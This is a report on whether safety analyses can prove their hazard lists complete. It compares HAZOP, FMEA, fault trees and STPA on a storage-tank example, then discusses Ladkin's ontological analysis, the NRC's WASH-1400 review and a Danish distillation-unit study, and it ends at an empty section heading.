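# Completeness of hazard identification: whether a safety analysis can show that it has missed nothing

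## Hazard analysis and the question of completeness

In hazard analysis, safety engineers try to work out how a system could cause harm before it does. The first step, hazard identification, produces a list of hazards. In *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, a doctoral thesis at the University of York, David Pumfrey (1999) counted 110 published techniques for safety work, 21 of them for hazard identification. The common methods make the search for hazards more orderly, but none of them provides proof that the search found everything.

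In *Ontological Analysis* (2005), Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, poses what he calls the completeness question: "Have you thought of everything? If yes, how do you know?" A formal proof can settle the question in some cases. Given a formal design and a written specification, a mathematician can prove that the design does everything the specification requires, but may not be able to prove that the specification requires the right things. In Ladkin's view, two of the standard methods, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), cannot answer the question at all. His own proposal aims at completeness relative to a formal description of the system, which is weaker than completeness about the system itself.

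### What hangs on the list

The vocabulary varies between industries, and Pumfrey complains about it. He follows a British defence standard in defining a hazard as a physical situation that can lead to an accident. The international HAZOP standard, issued in Britain as BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), defines it as a "potential source of harm". In this report, a hazard is a condition or event in a system that could lead to harm. Engineers record each hazard and how they are handling it in a hazard log, which they keep up to date. At the end of a project they deliver a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

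People who work on computer security and AI more often speak of a threat model, an account of how a system, or someone using it, could cause harm. Threat models for future AI systems serve the same purpose as hazard lists, so the question of completeness applies to them too. AI systems have also begun to do safety research, so an AI may draft the list of hazards that developers later use to check an AI.

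Hazard identification comes first in the safety process and, in Pumfrey's words, "sets the context for all subsequent activities". In risk assessment, analysts rate how severe and how likely the accident resulting from each listed hazard would be, often in broad bands that run from "catastrophic" to "negligible" and from "frequent" to "incredible". When a hazard rates too high, designers remove it if they can. Otherwise they make it rarer or milder, then add warnings, and as a last resort write a procedure. These decisions yield safety requirements, testers check the finished system against them, and the safety case collects the results. A later step may reveal a new hazard, but these steps are meant to deal with hazards already on the list, and a hazard that nobody wrote down is not rated, guarded against or tested for.

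According to Pumfrey, organisations very rarely build safety-critical systems in fields where they have no experience, so the first pass usually consists of deciding which hazards on a checklist of known ones apply. British Aerospace, for example, kept lists of hazards that its engineers had identified or met on a range of aircraft. A new project might add a few, as the Eurofighter did because it is aerodynamically unstable and needs active control to stay in the air. This approach is sensible for a company that has already built many aircraft, but it helps much less with a system that has no predecessors. Pumfrey found few systematic techniques for that case. Most textbooks recommend brainstorming, followed by a critical review of the suggestions.

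### Four searches of one tank

Analysts mostly use four methods to search systematically for hazards, and a small example shows how they differ. A storage tank receives liquid from road tankers through an inlet valve near its base. A level sensor reports the height of the liquid to a controller, which holds the valve open until the tank reaches its set level and then shuts it. An independent high-level trip, a switch with its own wiring, is mounted higher up the wall. If the liquid reaches the switch, the switch cuts the power to the inlet valve, and a spring closes the valve whatever the controller is doing.

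**HAZOP** starts from deviations. Engineers at the chemical company ICI devised it in the 1960s for new process plant. A team of about six people reviews the piping diagram: design engineers, operators, maintenance staff, and at least one expert who knows the chemistry but has had little to do with the project. A leader runs the meeting and a recorder takes notes. The team picks one flow in one pipe, names its properties (flow rate, pressure, temperature, composition), and applies a fixed set of guide words to each property, usually "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "other than" and "reverse". For each deviation, the team looks for possible causes and works out the consequences, taking into account any protection the design already has. If a deviation has both a plausible cause and a hazardous effect, the team proposes a change. Then it moves to the next pipe.

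On the tank, "more flow" leads to overfilling. Pumfrey reproduces a worksheet for a similar settling tank by Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer who wrote widely on the method. Under "more flow", Kletz lists a fault in the level control valve and someone bypassing the valve in error as causes. He gives the same consequence, overfilling, and the first action is to install a high-level alarm. "Reverse flow" leads to a spill if the valve is open when the driver uncouples the hose, because the contents of the tank run back out onto the ground.

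**FMEA** starts from components. The analyst lists each part of the system and the known ways it can fail, then uses a table to trace the effect of each failure on the surrounding subsystem and on the whole system. The level sensor can stick at a low reading, so that the controller keeps filling the tank and the trip has to stop the flow. It can also stick at a high reading, so that the tank runs dry. The valve can jam open or shut. The trip can fail to act, which looks harmless in the table because it has no effect until the controller also lets the level climb. FMEA usually considers failures one at a time, so the analyst has to remember to add a note about this combination.

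FMEA is a family of methods. Pumfrey cites a bibliography with about 50 different procedures for it, and he regards the versions suited to safety work as a way of confirming that a design meets previously set requirements. He also reports the harsher view of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that FMEA is a reliability analysis and has no place in a safety process. Pumfrey finds her view fair for some variants.

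**A fault tree** starts from one chosen accident and works backwards. Bell Laboratories and the United States Air Force developed the technique in the early 1960s to find out what might launch a Minuteman missile by mistake. The analyst writes the accident at the top of a diagram as the "top event" and identifies its immediate causes, without skipping ahead to an obvious cause further down. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must all occur. The analyst repeats the step for each cause until only basic events remain. Pumfrey's account includes the rule that miracles are not permitted, meaning that if a single failure would cause the accident, the analyst may not assume that a second failure will happen to mask it.

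For the tank the top event is "tank overflows". Its immediate cause is that the valve stays open when the tank is full. That happens if the valve has jammed open (V), or if the controller holds it open and the trip fails to cut the power (T). The controller holds it open if the sensor reads low (S) or the controller itself is faulty (C). In logical form:

overflow = V or ((S or C) and T)

The analyst then reads off the minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of basic events that are enough to cause the accident. There are three: {V}, {S, T} and {C, T}. The first contains only the jammed valve, which defeats both layers of protection at once because the trip, despite having its own switch and wiring, acts through the same valve as the controller. A fault tree is very good at showing such shared points of failure, and it also lets the analyst calculate how likely the accident is from the failure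 rates of the parts.

**STPA**, or systems-theoretic process analysis, starts from control actions. Leveson developed the theory behind it out of dissatisfaction with methods that trace accidents to broken parts, since many accidents involve software that did what its specification required, or people and machines that each acted reasonably on bad information. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, set out four steps, which Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, repeats in brief:

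1. Name the losses to prevent, and the hazards of the whole system that could lead to them.
2. Draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what commands what, and of the feedback that comes back.
3. For each command, ask when it would be unsafe.
4. Work out scenarios in which the unsafe command could occur, or in which a safe command would have no effect.

The first step is to list the system-level hazards, and Leveson and Thomas advise no more than about seven to ten. Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* lists only two in a training exercise on a chemical reactor, the release of a toxic chemical and the inability to make the product. For the tank, "liquid or vapour escapes" would be enough to start with.

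The third step relies on a fixed set of questions. A command can be unsafe because the controller fails to give it, gives it at all, gives it too early, too late or out of order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For example, if the command that opens the inlet valve never comes, the plant downstream runs out of liquid. If the command comes when the tank is already full, or lasts too long, the tank overflows. If it comes before the driver has coupled the hose, the contents spill out.

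In the fourth step, analysts work out why an unsafe control action might occur. A technician might switch the controller to manual to test the valve and forget to switch it back. The display still shows "automatic", so the operator starts a delivery and expects the valve to shut by itself. All of this can happen without any part breaking. The trip should still prevent an accident, but Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to keep the scenario on the list because STPA is a worst-case analysis and a safeguard may not work when it is needed.

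### What each search can reach

All four methods find an overflow that begins with a low reading from the sensor. They do much worse on two other accidents. In one, a driver connects a tanker that carries the wrong liquid, which reacts violently with what is already in the tank. In the other, a fire spreads from the unit next door.

| Method | Starting point | Wrong liquid reacts in the tank | Fire spreads from the next unit |
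|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | a deviation in a flow | found under "other than", if the team takes the words to cover a different material | found only if someone names a fire as a cause of high temperature |
| FMEA | a component's failure mode | no row for it: every component works | no row for it, unless the analyst adds outside causes |
| Fault tree for overflow | the chosen accident | outside the tree | outside the tree, except where fire causes an overflow |
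| STPA | a control action | found if the analyst thinks of that delivery as a context | usually outside the control structure |

The fault tree omits the reaction because the analyst asked how the tank could overflow, and a reaction in a half-full tank doesn't make it overflow. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes the method as starting with an undesired event, the top event, and stepping backwards to its causes. It adds that a fault tree is "not a model of all possible system failures", since it covers only the faults that contribute to its top event and that the analyst judges realistic. A second tree with "violent reaction in tank" as its top event would cover the wrong liquid, but somebody has to think of the reaction before drawing that tree, and this is the difficult step.

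HAZOP does better here, because "other than" prompts the team to imagine something in the pipe that the designer never intended. How much better depends on how the team interprets the guide word. In a table for students, Borrelli (2015), in *HAZOP*, applies "other than" to flow and gets "deviating material", which describes the wrong-liquid case. Pumfrey, who calls "other than" a catch-all that needs careful interpretation, explains it in a table as any state other than normal operation, with startup, shutdown and maintenance as examples. A team that took the second reading could spend its time usefully on maintenance and move on without mentioning the wrong tanker. It might still come close under "as well as", which covers impurities. The BSI standard describes the examination as a creative process and relies on specialists who show "intuition and good judgement". The guide words make sure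 that the team asks a question about every pipe, but the team has to come up with the answers.

STPA appears to have a stronger claim to completeness. Leveson and Thomas write that their four categories of unsafe control action are "provably complete". This is plausible for the categories themselves, since a command is either absent or present, and if present it can only be wrong in itself or in its timing. But they also insist that a command is unsafe only in some context, and no rule generates the contexts. "The controller opens the valve while the tank is full" and "the controller opens the valve while the wrong tanker is connected" fall into the same category. An analyst can write down the first, see that the category has an entry, and move on without identifying the second.

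The fire is harder for everyone to identify. A HAZOP team works through the plant in small sections called nodes, so an event that affects several nodes at once doesn't belong to any one of them. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, recommends adding "global nodes" that represent the whole process, so that the team has a place to discuss events such as floods and power cuts. A team without a global node may still identify the fire under "more temperature" if someone looks beyond the diagram and remembers what is on the other side of the wall. STPA can also miss the fire because, as Leveson and Thomas acknowledge, a control structure shows commands and feedback but does not typically capture physical proximity or the spread of fire.

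Engineers fill this gap with further methods. Pumfrey describes common-cause analysis, which looks for events such as fire that can disable several supposedly independent parts together, and zonal analysis, which looks at what sits next to what. On the tank, these methods would also be useful because a hazard missing from the analysis can make the probability calculated for an included hazard wrong. The fault tree treats a low sensor reading and a failed trip as independent events, so their probabilities are multiplied. Heat that ruins the sensor may well ruin the switch a metre above it, and then the product is far too small.

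Running several methods on one system therefore helps, because each has a different starting point. It still does not answer Ladkin's question, "how do you know?", because each added method covers a gap that somebody had already noticed in the earlier ones.

### Wrong, wrongly rated, absent

A list of hazards can contain a wrong entry, give a correct entry the wrong rating, or omit an entry it should have.

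Reviewers can check the entries in a hazard log against drawings, failure data and chemistry, although they do overlook some errors. Suppose the log for the tank lists loss of the high-level trip as a consequence of a controller fault. Anyone with the wiring diagram can see that the trip does not run through the controller, and can strike the entry out. If the log lists an overflow of petrol as "negligible", a reviewer who knows what petrol does will quickly object.

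If the log has no entry for the wrong liquid, it looks the same as it would if the two liquids mixed harmlessly. Every hazard it lists may have a correct rating, a suitable safeguard and a test that the safeguard passed.

Some invented figures show how far this can mislead. Say the valve jams open during a delivery once in 10,000 years, the sensor sticks low once in 100 years, the controller fails once in 100 years, and the trip fails on one demand in 100. The fault tree then gives the yearly frequency of an overflow as roughly

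0.0001 + (0.01 + 0.01) × 0.01 = 0.0003,

or about once in 3,300 years. Now let the wrong liquid arrive and react once in 1,000 years. That accident is more than three times as frequent as the overflow, and it appears nowhere in the calculation. If the owner spends money on a better valve and a second trip and cuts the overflow figure tenfold, the safety case will show a 90 per cent reduction in risk. The true frequency of accidents, counting both kinds, falls from 0.0013 a year to 0.00103, which is about 21 per cent. Better arithmetic on the listed hazards would not reveal the discrepancy.

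Good record-keeping makes some omissions visible. Pumfrey distinguishes two styles of HAZOP record. In recording by exception, the team writes down only the deviations it judged hazardous. In complete recording, it writes down every deviation it discussed and gives a reason for each one it dismissed. He notes that complete recording has largely replaced the older style. It is plainly better for finding omissions, because a reviewer can see that the team never applied "other than" to the inlet pipe, or that it did so and dismissed the wrong liquid because all deliveries come from one supplier. The reviewer can check that reason with the supplier. But the record shows only which questions the team asked and what it answered. If the row for "other than" lists only startup and maintenance, it looks complete. To notice the missing tanker, the reviewer has to think of it independently, which amounts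 to doing that part of the search again.

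## What can and cannot be proved about a list of hazards

A reviewer who repeats the search and finds nothing new has not proved that the list is complete. Whether this can be proved depends on what "complete" means. A list has relative completeness if it contains every hazard that can be expressed in a given model of the system. It has absolute completeness if it contains every hazard the real system has. An analyst can prove relative completeness, and the storage tank is small enough to show how.

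### Sixteen states of a tank

The tank needs one change. So far the high-level trip has acted through the same inlet valve as the controller, so that a jammed valve defeated both. Suppose the owner has since given the trip a shut-off valve of its own, further up the pipe. Four things can now fail. The inlet valve can jam open (V), the sensor can read low (S), the controller can hold the inlet valve open by mistake (C), and the trip, including its new valve, can fail to stop the flow (T). The tank overflows if any of the first three keeps the liquid coming and the trip doesn't stop it:

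overflow = (V or S or C) and T

Each failure has either happened or not, so the model has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 states. The table shows all of them.

| Failures other than the trip | Trip works | Trip has failed |
|---|---|---|
| none | no overflow | no overflow |
| V | no overflow | overflow |
| S | no overflow | overflow |
| C | no overflow | overflow |
| V, S | no overflow | overflow |
| V, C | no overflow | overflow |
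| S, C | no overflow | overflow |
| V, S, C | no overflow | overflow |

Seven states in the table lead to an overflow, and the minimal cut sets are {V, T}, {S, T} and {C, T}. Each pair is minimal because no single failure in the table causes an overflow. All seven states include T and at least one of V, S and C, so each contains a listed pair, and there can't be a fourth minimal cut set. This is a mathematical proof, which a sceptic can check in two minutes without relying on the analyst's imagination.

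The *Fault Tree Handbook*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued in 1981, works through a similar exercise for a fuel system. Two parallel lines feed a motor, and each line has a block valve followed by a control valve. Each of the four valves can fail open or fail closed. A table called a double failure matrix pairs every failure with every other. There are 24 combinations, excluding pairs in which one valve fails both ways. In two of them, both valves in one line fail open, so nobody can shut off the fuel. In four others, one valve in each line fails closed, so no fuel reaches the motor.

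The handbook recommends the matrix only for fairly simple systems, and it calls finding all the combinations of failures in a complex one "a truly Herculean task". Each part that can either work or fail doubles the number of states, so a system with 40 such parts has more than a trillion. Software can do much of this work, but more work on the same matrix would not solve another problem with the fuel system. Although the handbook mentions that the control valves can be partly open, the matrix has only the columns "open" and "closed". It is complete for valves that fail fully open or fully closed, but it omits a control valve stuck halfway, with the motor getting half its fuel.

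The proof for the tank has the same limit. Suppose the controller and the trip share a power supply, and a surge can both freeze the controller with the inlet valve open and weld the trip's relay so that the trip can't act. After such a surge, the tank is in the state {C, T}. That state is on the list, but as two failures that have to coincide, whereas here one event causes both. The model has no letter for the power supply, so the analyst can't represent that event in it.

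Adding a letter P for the surge gives a larger model:

overflow = ((V or S or C) and T) or P

The new model has 32 states, of which 23 overflow, and the list of minimal cut sets gains a fourth entry, {P}. The earlier proof still holds for the earlier model, but the old list may have left out the most likely way for the actual tank to overflow. At the failure rates assumed earlier, the controller and the trip fail together about once in 10,000 years. A surge that comes once in 1,000 years would be ten times as frequent.

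Including the wrong liquid requires a bigger change to the model, because a violent reaction in a half-full tank is not an overflow. The analyst has to add a letter W for the wrong liquid and a second kind of accident, so that harm means an overflow or W. The model now has 64 states, and 55 of them are harmful. Checking all 64 is as rigorous as checking the first 16, but it leaves the same doubt about whether the list of hazards is complete, because the model still has no letter for the fire in the next unit.

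Enlarging the model further doesn't remove the doubt. To prove that the model has a letter for everything that matters, the analyst would need premises covering everything that matters in and around the tank. Somebody would have to write those premises too, and could leave something out.

### Making the unproved part small

Ladkin accepts this limit. In his Ontological Analysis, he tries to confine the unprovable part to a description short enough for people to inspect properly.

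The idea came out of a telecommunications project in the mid-1990s, when Ladkin's group and colleagues in Montreal wanted to verify the Radio Link Protocol, which mobile phones used to exchange data. The usual approach was to think of properties the system should always have and prove that the design had them. Ladkin disliked this because nobody could tell whether they had thought of all the properties. His group instead began with an extremely simple description of the protocol's purpose, which is that messages come out in the order they went in. In formal terms this is a queue, with two data structures (a sequence, and the set of things that can be in it) and two operations (adding an item at one end and removing one at the other).

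They then added detail gradually until they reached the actual protocol. At each step they proved that the new description was a refinement of the one before, which means roughly that the simpler description allows everything the more detailed system does. Ladkin wanted each step to be simple, even trivial, and didn't mind how many there were. His colleague Dirk Henkel wrote out the proofs by hand, which took over 100 pages.

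If every step holds, the finished design does whatever the first description requires. Any gap in the requirements must then come from the first description, which is only a few lines long.

For safety work, Ladkin adds a requirement that the analyst list, at every level of detail, all the objects in the description, their properties and their relations to one another. This list is the ontology that gives the method its name, and it defines a formal language. The analyst then looks for every accident and hazard that can be expressed in that language. For each one, the analyst works out the causes, using a counterfactual test (would the event have happened without this factor?), and chooses countermeasures. The analyst then does a second causal analysis of the system with the countermeasures in place to check that they work.

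For the tank, the first description might have three objects (the tank, the liquid and the surroundings) and one relation, "is in". The only hazard it can express is that the liquid is in the surroundings. The next description might add a pipe and a liquid level, which makes it possible to write "the level is above the rim". Later descriptions would add the valve, the sensor, the controller and the trip, along with the four letters.

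The wrong delivery is the clearest example of the benefit. The first description refers to "the liquid", as if there could only be one. In a few lines of text, a reviewer has a fair chance of noticing this and asking which liquid. In a long HAZOP record, the same assumption might not appear on any particular page. Even with the short text, the method doesn't guarantee that anyone will ask.

Ladkin points out that the procedure also has a gap, because the analyst is supposed to consider every hazard the language can express and it isn't obvious how to list them all. His group applied the HAZOP guide words to the vocabulary. This improves on an ordinary HAZOP because the team works from a written list of objects and relations, and an outsider can check that it skipped none. The team could run through every combination of a few terms, as with the 16 states, but with hundreds of terms, the claim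 that the list is complete even relative to the language depends partly on how well the guide words work.

The queue was also a lucky case, because reliable message transmission happens to match a structure that almost every computer science student meets in the first term. Ladkin warns that other systems may be harder to describe. It is hard to think of an equally short and uncontroversial description of a safe chemical plant. The notation is also demanding, and he needed a year and some help to become fluent in it. He allows analysts to work informally as long as they write down what they would have to prove, and he thinks that stating what must be proved matters more than proving it. This is sensible when a project has a limited budget, but the resulting list of hazards may come with proofs that nobody has done.

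### Ladkin and Rae

In January 2016 Matthew Squair, an Australian engineer, asked a mailing list on system safety whether functional hazard analysis finds all the functional hazards it should. In this method, analysts consider what would happen if each function of a system went wrong. Squair's project was about to commit to a large programme of this analysis.

In the thread *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, Ladkin (2016) thought it odd that people call completeness impossible when hazard analysis teams spend so much time discussing it. He advised teams to state an objective criterion of relative completeness, show that they have found every hazard that falls under it, and then ask what the criterion fails to cover. He did not claim that such a proof covers the whole system.

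Drew Rae (2016), a safety researcher at Griffith University in Australia, replied in the same thread that a risk assessment can go wrong in three ways. It can miss things that lie outside its bounds or that disappear when the analyst simplifies the system into a model. It can be incomplete internally, which was the problem Ladkin had addressed. Or the people doing it may not understand the hazards they found well enough to control them. Rae agreed that the question of internal completeness has a definite answer in theory, but only if the analyst can build a complete causal model for the properties of interest and keep it accurate. In practice the analysis can lag behind the design. In the worst case he had seen, a team applied functional hazard analysis to the requirements document and finished two years after the design was final.

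Ladkin answered that, as far as he knew, neither Rae nor another critic in the thread had ever carried out an ontological analysis. He wrote that people had told him for thirty years that formal methods were impractical, and that in that time it had become routine to deliver critical software that is demonstrably free of run-time errors.

Rae thought this missed the point because "strengthening internal validity weakens external validity". He argued that the more effort goes into making a model analysable, the less it resembles the real world, and the more likely the safety problems are to lie outside the analysis. He also thought it was up to Ladkin to prove that a company designs better systems when it uses the technique, and he compared advocates who say "just try it" to homeopaths. Ladkin did not address this trade-off in his last message. He repeated that relative completeness matters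 to people who do hazard analysis commercially, and that they can achieve it and demonstrate it objectively to third parties such as assessors.

The two positions are more compatible than their tone suggests. An assessor can check a claim of relative completeness, and few other claims in a hazard log are as easy to check. Rae is right that such a check is not evidence that the finished system is safer. But his trade-off seems too strong as a general law. Adding the power supply to the tank made the model more realistic, and an analyst could still check every state. A weaker version of his point is hard to dispute. Each new letter doubles the number of states, so an analyst who has promised an exhaustive check has a reason to leave letters out.

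### Systems that seem closed

Ladkin's example of run-time errors suggests a more ambitious reply to the sceptic, which is that some systems may be closed enough for someone to list everything that can go wrong.

A run-time error is a fault that occurs while a program runs, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of a table. The definition of the programming language determines which operations can cause one. There are finitely many kinds, no new kind can turn up later, and a proof can rule out each of them at every point in the program. The same is true of the queue. Whoever writes the rules of such a system decides what can happen in it, so a list of what can go wrong can be complete without qualification.

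Such a proof works only if the harm is also defined inside the formal system. A program with no run-time errors can still open the inlet valve when the tank is full, if its requirements specify that. The proof also assumes that the processor behaves as its manual describes, but a processor is a physical object that can overheat and may then behave differently.

The *Fault Tree Handbook* distinguishes primary faults from secondary faults. A primary fault occurs in conditions that the component was built to withstand, as when a pressure tank ruptures below its rated pressure because of a bad weld. A secondary fault occurs outside those conditions, as when the same tank ruptures because the pressure has exceeded its rating. With enough testing, engineers might come close to a full list of a component's primary faults. To list the causes of its secondary faults, they would have to know everything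 outside the component that could push conditions out of range.

So for a physical system, "closed" means that nothing off the list can affect it in a way that matters. This is an empirical claim, and engineers can have very good evidence for it, for instance if a sealed device has worked for twenty years in thousands of identical installations. The reply therefore has some force, more for a door interlock than for a chemical works. But the evidence comes from experience, and it stops applying when somebody installs the device in a hotter room.

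### One new hazard is enough

Finding a single missing hazard proves that a list is incomplete, but no number of searches that find nothing new can prove that it is complete.

The surge in the power supply shows that the three-entry list for the tank was never absolutely complete. The proof of relative completeness still holds, because the 16-state model cannot represent a surge. An analyst can therefore still truthfully claim that the list is complete relative to the model, even after an accident caused by a hazard that wasn't on it. Readers of a safety case need to know which model the word "complete" refers to.

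Ladkin cites a worked hazard analysis that Nancy Leveson had published in a book. In 2010 the computer scientist Daniel Jackson examined it with formal methods and found it incomplete. Jan Sanders then applied ontological analysis to the same example and found features that Jackson had missed as well. Ladkin offers this as support for his method, and it is some evidence for it. But it also shows that being the most recent analysis is little evidence of completeness, since Jackson's was the most recent until Sanders tried.

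Fruitless searches still count for something, and a little probability shows how much. Suppose an engineer is 90 per cent sure that a list lacks at least one hazard, and that a fresh search would find a missing hazard half the time. If five independent searches find nothing, the chance that something is missing falls to

(0.9 × 0.5⁵) / (0.9 × 0.5⁵ + 0.1) ≈ 0.22.

The drop from 90 per cent to 22 depends entirely on the assumption that each search had an even chance of finding the missing hazard. If the method cannot express that hazard, no search can find it, and the figure stays at 90 per cent however many searches are made. The searches come back empty in both cases, so the engineer cannot tell from the results which case applies.

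Philosophers of science have argued about a closely related problem. Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if the true theory was among the candidates. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), P. Kyle Stanford argues from the history of science that it often wasn't. Scientists repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that fitted their evidence about as well as the theory they accepted, and later scientists accepted one of those alternatives. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives and sees no reason to think today's scientists are exempt.

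Michael Devitt, in *Are Unconceived Alternatives a Problem for Scientific Realism?* (2011), replies that scientific methods have improved, so the failures of earlier scientists are a poor guide to how often scientists fail today. Safety engineers could make a similar argument, because their methods are better than in the 1960s and they have decades of accident reports to learn from. The argument seems fairly strong for the hundredth refinery of a familiar type, but much weaker for the first system of a new kind, which has no accident reports yet.

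### What the nuclear regulator did about it

The US nuclear industry met this problem early because it tried to put a number on its total risk. In 1975 the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which estimated the probability and consequences of a reactor accident. The study combined fault trees with event trees, which work forwards from a first failure through the ways an accident could develop. The total is too low if the analysts have left out a large source of risk. In 1977 the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study.

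Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound but found that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. They wrote that it is "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when constructing event trees and fault trees. They thought what matters is whether analysts can show with reasonable assurance that they have omitted only small contributions to risk.

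They also asked whether the study had missed anything significant, meaning anything that would at least double the overall risk. This was more useful than asking whether the analysis was complete, since nobody claims to have treated every possible accident. The study could have missed something significant if the team had lacked the engineering insight to write down an important sequence of failures, or if it had stopped calculating too soon.

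The second worry was easier to deal with. The study team had identified many improbable sequences and left them out, and rough estimates could show their total contribution. The team judged the total to be small. Lewis and colleagues had no reason to doubt this, although they had not checked it independently.

For sequences that nobody had written down, the group had to rely on experience, and its members were "of mixed minds". In the three years since the study appeared, nobody had shown that a new sequence would double or triple the estimated risk. Reactors had by then run for several hundred reactor-years, and precursors of any major accidents the study had missed might have been expected to start showing up. The group knew of none, except possibly a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Some members concluded that unidentified sequences would add at most a small multiple to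 the risk, well short of a factor of ten. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give much confidence that the combined risk from known and unknown sequences was well below the limit set by experience.

His doubt looks reasonable, because several hundred reactor-years put only a loose upper limit on the frequency of core melts. According to the group, the study's estimate was less than a hundred times below that limit. Missing sequences could have made the true risk several times higher without this being evident from the accident record. The argument from precursors is better, because precursors are more common than accidents, but it assumes that engineers would recognise a precursor to an accident they had never imagined.

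The NRC responded with a policy statement withdrawing any past endorsement of the study's executive summary and accepting that the study's peer review had been inadequate. It later included the limit in the instructions in its *Fault Tree Handbook*, which contains the warning about fault trees that NASA would repeat almost word for word. The handbook notes that, in theory, a system can fail in infinitely many ways. A fault tree covers "only the most credible faults as assessed by the analyst", so the list depends on the analyst's judgment.

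The NRC's current *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) covers probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the kind of analysis that WASH-1400 pioneered. It distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty that come from lack of knowledge. Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers that go into the model, such as how often a pump fails. Model uncertainty arises when experts disagree about how to represent something, such as how the seals on a coolant pump behave when they lose their cooling. The problem discussed here is called completeness uncertainty, which comes from contributors to risk that the model doesn't account for.

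Completeness uncertainty can be known or unknown. It is known when the analysts can name what is missing, such as an earthquake analysis, accidents during shutdown, or fires that an earthquake starts. They may have left out such fires because they thought the contribution to risk was negligible or lacked the resources to model it.

Drouin and colleagues also count as known some phenomena "whose potential existence has not been recognized", which is odd, because nobody can know about an unrecognized omission. Their examples, ageing and the effects of how a plant is organised, are better described as phenomena analysts know about but don't agree on how to model.

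When analysts know that a contributor is missing, they can extend the model to include it or do a bounding analysis, which assumes the worst plausible case and shows that even then the contribution is small. Drouin and colleagues state that this works only for known sources of incompleteness. For unknown ones, they turn to other means, such as safety margins. In the tank example, an engineer who has left out the fire next door can assume the largest fire the neighbouring unit could produce and work out its effect on the sensor and the trip. The engineer cannot assume a worst case for the wrong liquid if nobody has thought of that hazard.

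## What accident investigations found missing from the lists

Some hazards that a team missed come to light later, when the system runs or fails. But a hazard that causes an accident may have been on the team's list, and an investigator can check the original analysis to find out. Suppose the wrong liquid reaches the tank and reacts. The team may never have thought of this. They may have listed it but dismissed it because all deliveries came from one supplier. Or they may have taken it seriously but controlled it badly, with a warning label on the hose coupling that the driver didn't read. Strictly speaking, the list was incomplete only in the first case.

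### A distillation unit in Denmark

The most useful study of this kind began with a new plant rather than an accident. Around 1980 the Danish company Grindsted Products was building a small unit to distil methanol out of a chemical product, and J. R. Taylor of Risø National Laboratory used it to test methods of hazard analysis. *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) follows the analysis through design, construction and the first start-up in November 1980. The main danger was a release of methanol, which is poisonous and, more seriously, flammable.

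The team searched for hazards in four ways. They began with a HAZOP of the drawings. They then did an action error analysis, which examines each step of the operating procedure for the effects of operator errors, such as acting too early, too late or on the wrong object. The third search used a "hazard tree", a checklist arranged like a fault tree and based on some 2,000 accident reports. This search took three people about 20 minutes and revealed one overlooked hazard. Finally, two people checked the plant itself.

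Taylor and colleagues counted about 200 significant hazards that an analyst could have identified from the diagrams. Checks during start-up found about twenty more that no diagram would have revealed. For example, because of how the fitters had installed some drain cocks, opening one sent a jet of hot water against the covering of a nearby pipe and splashed the operator. The table gives the cumulative results, and its last column uses a total of 220.

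| Searches so far | Share of the hazards visible on diagrams | Approximate number | Share of all 220 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | 35% | 70 | 32% |
| plus action error analysis | 99% | 198 | 90% |
| plus hazard tree | 99.5% | 199 | 90% |
| plus checks by the safety officer | 100% | 200 | 91% |

The 35 per cent is a slightly unfair measure of HAZOP. The team did the study before the operating procedures were written, and a batch plant has no single normal state, because a valve that should be open at one step should be shut at the next. Without the procedures, the team could hardly ask what would happen if an operator forgot to close a valve. HAZOP might have done better on a plant that runs continuously.

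The 90 per cent, on the other hand, is probably too high. Taylor and colleagues state that it assumes all hazards had been found by the time they wrote, immediately after start-up. They called their work a "Half Term Report" and expected to need several years of operation to judge it. If those years had revealed another 40 hazards, the share found at the desk would have fallen from 90 per cent to about 77. The study also left out repair and maintenance, so hazards from that work are missing from both the list and the total. The percentages count all hazards equally, whether the result is an overfilled drum or a methanol fire. The team had defined a second measure, the share of the expected loss that an analysis finds, which would be more informative but much harder to calculate.

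The problems during start-up included all three kinds of failure. The analysis missed one problem, in which the residue left after distillation formed a slow scum that kept operators from filling a drum in one go. The engineers found this difficult to explain even after they had seen it.

The HAZOP team had considered another hazard, that the product might freeze and block the condenser, but dismissed it as not serious. They reasoned that the cooling water should normally be warm enough and that a burst disc would relieve any pressure. The water was sometimes cooler than they had expected, and the condenser blocked more often than they had assumed.

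The most dangerous problem was one the team had already recognised in general terms and partly fixed. A single failure in the controller's output circuits could open the valve at the bottom of the kettle at any time, even when the kettle was full of boiling methanol. The team had changed some interlocks and fitted self-closing nozzles to most of the receiving tanks, but had hesitated to put a second valve on the kettle because thick residue might freeze in it. Someone then wrote an ambiguous note on the action sheet, and nothing more was done until the last days of testing. Taylor and colleagues concluded that after solving a safety problem, a team should analyse the solution.

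Their explanation of the omissions fits the distinction between relative and absolute completeness. They considered HAZOP "internally complete", at least in its starting points, for a plant described by its flows and stores of mass and energy. But their worksheets had no entry for the height of a vessel, which is also a source of energy, and they overlooked a route by which methanol could run back down a riser and escape through a pump. In an earlier report, *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, Taylor (1981) asked analysts to know which types of hazard they had found and which they had not investigated. This is hard to do, as the distillation team learned that height was missing only when it caused trouble.

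### How a team comes to miss an accident

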